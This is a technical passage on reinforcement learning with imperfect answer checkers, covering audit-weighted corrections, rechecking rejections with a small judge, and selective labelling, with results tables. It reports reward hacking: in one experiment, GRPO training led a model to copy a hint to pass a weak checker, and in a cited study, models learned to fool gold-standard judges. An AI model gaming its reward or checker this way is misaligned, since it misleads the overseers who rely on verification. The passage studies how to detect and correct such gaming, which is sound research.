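Moya and colleagues, who study wrong answers that the checker accepts, prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. If the right and wrong labels on the accepted answers were swapped, the checker would return the same verdicts, so a training method that uses only those verdicts would make the same updates. An update that makes wrong answers less likely and keeps the right ones under one labelling would do the reverse under the other. So no such method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

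More data from the same checker does not help. Neither does a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the penalty does not depend on which answers are right. But the proof shows only that no method is guaranteed to work. A method may still work on a particular task, and knowledge of the task may exclude one of the two labellings.

The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. The impossibility result still holds without this assumption, because allowing wrong rejections only adds labellings that fit the data. But Moya and colleagues' proposed remedy does depend on the assumption.

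That remedy, projected audit correction, audits accepted outputs at random and weights each error it finds by the inverse of its audit probability. It uses these errors to estimate the parameter change that would make accepted errors more likely. It then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and subtracts the rest from the ordinary GRPO step. If every right answer is accepted, the acceptance rate is the rate of right answers plus the rate of accepted errors, so a small correction that leaves the acceptance rate unchanged must move probability from errors to right answers. If the checker also rejects some right answers, total correctness can still fall, because those rejected answers may become rarer.

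The researchers tested this on a half-billion-parameter model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out the resulting 12 digits. The checker tested only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and an error earlier, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The table gives averages over five runs of 20 rounds each, measured on separate test prompts.

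| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Right | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected audit correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected audit correction | half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected audit correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without the projection | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

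Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs instead of all of them reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by about two points, which is no larger than the spread between runs. The projection mainly affected how quickly accuracy improved. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% when the projection was used and 65.6% when it wasn't, but the final results were similar.

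The conditions were favourable because the audits made no mistakes and the starting model already solved almost a third of the problems, so training had correct answers to reinforce.

### From accepted errors to missing verdicts

The label-swapping argument also applies within a set of inconclusive outputs. If ten programs crash the test server, the developer can't tell from records of the crashes which programs were right. But when passes are trustworthy, training can in principle move probability from inconclusive outputs to confirmed ones, an option missing from the setting Moya and colleagues study. This reduces the number of unchecked errors without lowering the total share of right answers, although it may eliminate right answers of a kind the checker cannot confirm. Giving inconclusive outputs zero reward pushes training in roughly this direction.

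The impossibility applies fully when a pass is only weak evidence that an output is correct, as when a test suite finds no bugs. It also applies to prompts where the checker can never confirm an answer.

The correction fits inconclusive outputs only if the developer first counts them as passes, because scoring them 0 would create the false negatives that the correction's guarantee excludes. Inconclusive outputs are easier to handle in one respect, because the log identifies them. An audit of missing verdicts can therefore skip every output the checker judged, whereas an audit for accepted errors has to sample from everything the checker accepted.

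### Rechecking a matcher's rejections

If the second judge takes little enough compute, it can recheck every doubtful case, and no weights are necessary. Xu, Li and colleagues use TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck only the answers that a matcher rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer. Another system that tried rules first and then a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

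A judge that can only overturn rejections removes false negatives but may add false positives. If the errors of the rule-based matcher and language-model judge discussed earlier are independent, sending every rejection to the judge cuts false negatives on MATH-500 from 10.4% to 1.7% but raises false positives from zero to 33.6%. The reward gap J falls from 0.90 to 0.65, so adding the judge does more harm than good. The judge would help in this example only if it accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

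Cai and colleagues compared several ways of using the same small model. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based matcher | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge alone | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
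| Matcher, with rejections rechecked | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rechecks used to correct the update | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone did worse than the plain matcher on three of the four models, which conflicts with TinyV's reported gains. Differences in the models and training data may explain some of the conflict. False positives from the second judge may also have contributed, since using that kind of judge alone produced the worst of the trained models in every column.

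### Correcting the update from a sample

The method in the last row of the table uses second verdicts to estimate the matcher's error rate. At each step, Cai and colleagues send a random share of the matcher's rejections to the small model, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the matcher accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the small model overturns 10 of the 70 rejections it sees. Scaled up to all 700 rejections, that makes 100 right answers rejected, so the matcher rejected an estimated quarter of the 400 right answers. A running average over recent steps smooths the estimate.

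This rate, ρ⁻, sets the weights in the correction described earlier, which Cai and colleagues call the forward correction. When ρ⁻ is 25%, a pass has a weight of +0.25 and a rejection has a weight of −0.75.

The backward correction instead replaces the reward *r* with

$$\frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the backward correction scores a pass as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. It needs both error rates, and it becomes noisy when they add up to nearly 1. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates of these rates, the backward correction got worse when the estimates were too high, while the forward correction barely changed.

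Both corrections only shift and rescale the rewards, so GRPO's normalization would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore leave that normalization out.

Why the forward correction helps is unclear. If errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and the correction only adds a constant to every reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this constant doesn't change the average update in the simplest case, and attribute its effect to clipping and other training details. Another likely factor is that groups with eight rejections, which produce no update under GRPO, now lower the probability of all eight answers.

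In the test where errors depended on format, the checker wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The forward correction helped there too. Cai and colleagues report 17.6% without it and 31.9% with it. These figures differ slightly from the survey's, given earlier.

But a single rate favors easy formats over hard ones. If the two are equally common, ρ⁻ is 25%. A right answer then has an average weight of +0.2 in an easy format and −0.2 in a hard one, so the model still gains by switching to easy formats. Weighted audits of individual rejections would give right answers the same average reward in both formats.

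The forward correction also failed in a study by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi describe, even with the true error rates. The answer key contained errors drawn from the model's own wrong answers, and only verifying the labels again worked. On a mislabelled question, the checker always accepts the model's most common wrong answer and rejects the right one. No constant weight can reverse that, because the error depends on the question.

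### Choosing which problems to label

A developer with few second verdicts may want to use them where they matter most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, training a model without an answer key. The model answered each problem eight times and the majority answer served as the label, but the trainer could obtain the true label for 20% of problems.

They measure the value of a true label by how much it would change the eight advantages, calculated as the distance between the lists before and after the change. In a group where five outputs answer A, two answer B and one answers C, the distance is zero if A is right, 2.8 if none of the three answers is right, and 5.3 if B is right. The most valuable labels are therefore for problems where the majority is wrong but some outputs are right.

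Computing this distance requires the true label, so the practical method, CARE, predicts the distance instead. One small classifier uses the model's internal activations, answer lengths and spread of answers to estimate whether the majority answer is right. The trainer keeps the majority label for the problems that look most reliable, up to 25% of the total. A second classifier predicts which of the remaining problems would gain most from a true label. The trainer gets true labels for those and discards the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

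| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest distance, majority for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Training collapsed with random labels and with majority answers alone. CARE prevented the collapse and came within about one point of full labelling on two of the three models.

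This result is weak evidence against random auditing, because the random version still trained on majority answers for the other 80% of problems, including all the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues masked those problems and trained only on the random 20%, the results improved. The random labels also had no extra weight, so they could not make up for the remaining errors. The failure shows that a few correct labels do not cancel many wrong ones, but it is not much evidence about weighted audits.

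A separate weakness of targeting is that CARE never buys a label for a problem that its first classifier rates as reliable. Both classifiers learn from the labels the trainer has bought, so a confident mistake about a new kind of answer could go unnoticed. The policy's behaviour also affects the classifiers' inputs, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a policy learns to look reliable.

A developer can combine the two approaches by varying the audit probability and weighting each verdict by the inverse of its audit probability. Suppose half of the 1,000 inconclusive outputs are looping programs, of which 20 are right, and the other half are inconclusive because of server crashes, of which 380 are right. Auditing 4% of the first kind and 16% of the second still takes 100 audits, with weights of 25 and 6.25, and lowers the standard error from 60 to 50. If the majority vote supplies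 the guess *b* in the reward formula, the most useful audits are of outputs where the vote is probably wrong. CARE also targets these outputs. The average reward stays correct as long as every output has some chance of being audited.

### When no better judge exists

Sometimes nobody can settle the question, or the only second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Adding more judges of the same kind then helps little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier models overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent errors.

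A stronger judge is not always safer either. In another study they cite, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used as the gold standard, so audits by that judge would have confirmed the false passes.

When no program can reliably compare answers with a reference answer, the trainer can use as the reward the probability that the policy assigns to the reference after its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, one such reward ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based matcher and 69% for a model-based one. This reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

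Without a reference or a trustworthy judge, training can use only signals such as agreement among the model's own answers. Several methods delay the collapse that these signals cause, but none can correct an error that most answers share. Developers can sometimes change the task instead, for example by asking for a counterexample or a formal proof that an existing checker can test.
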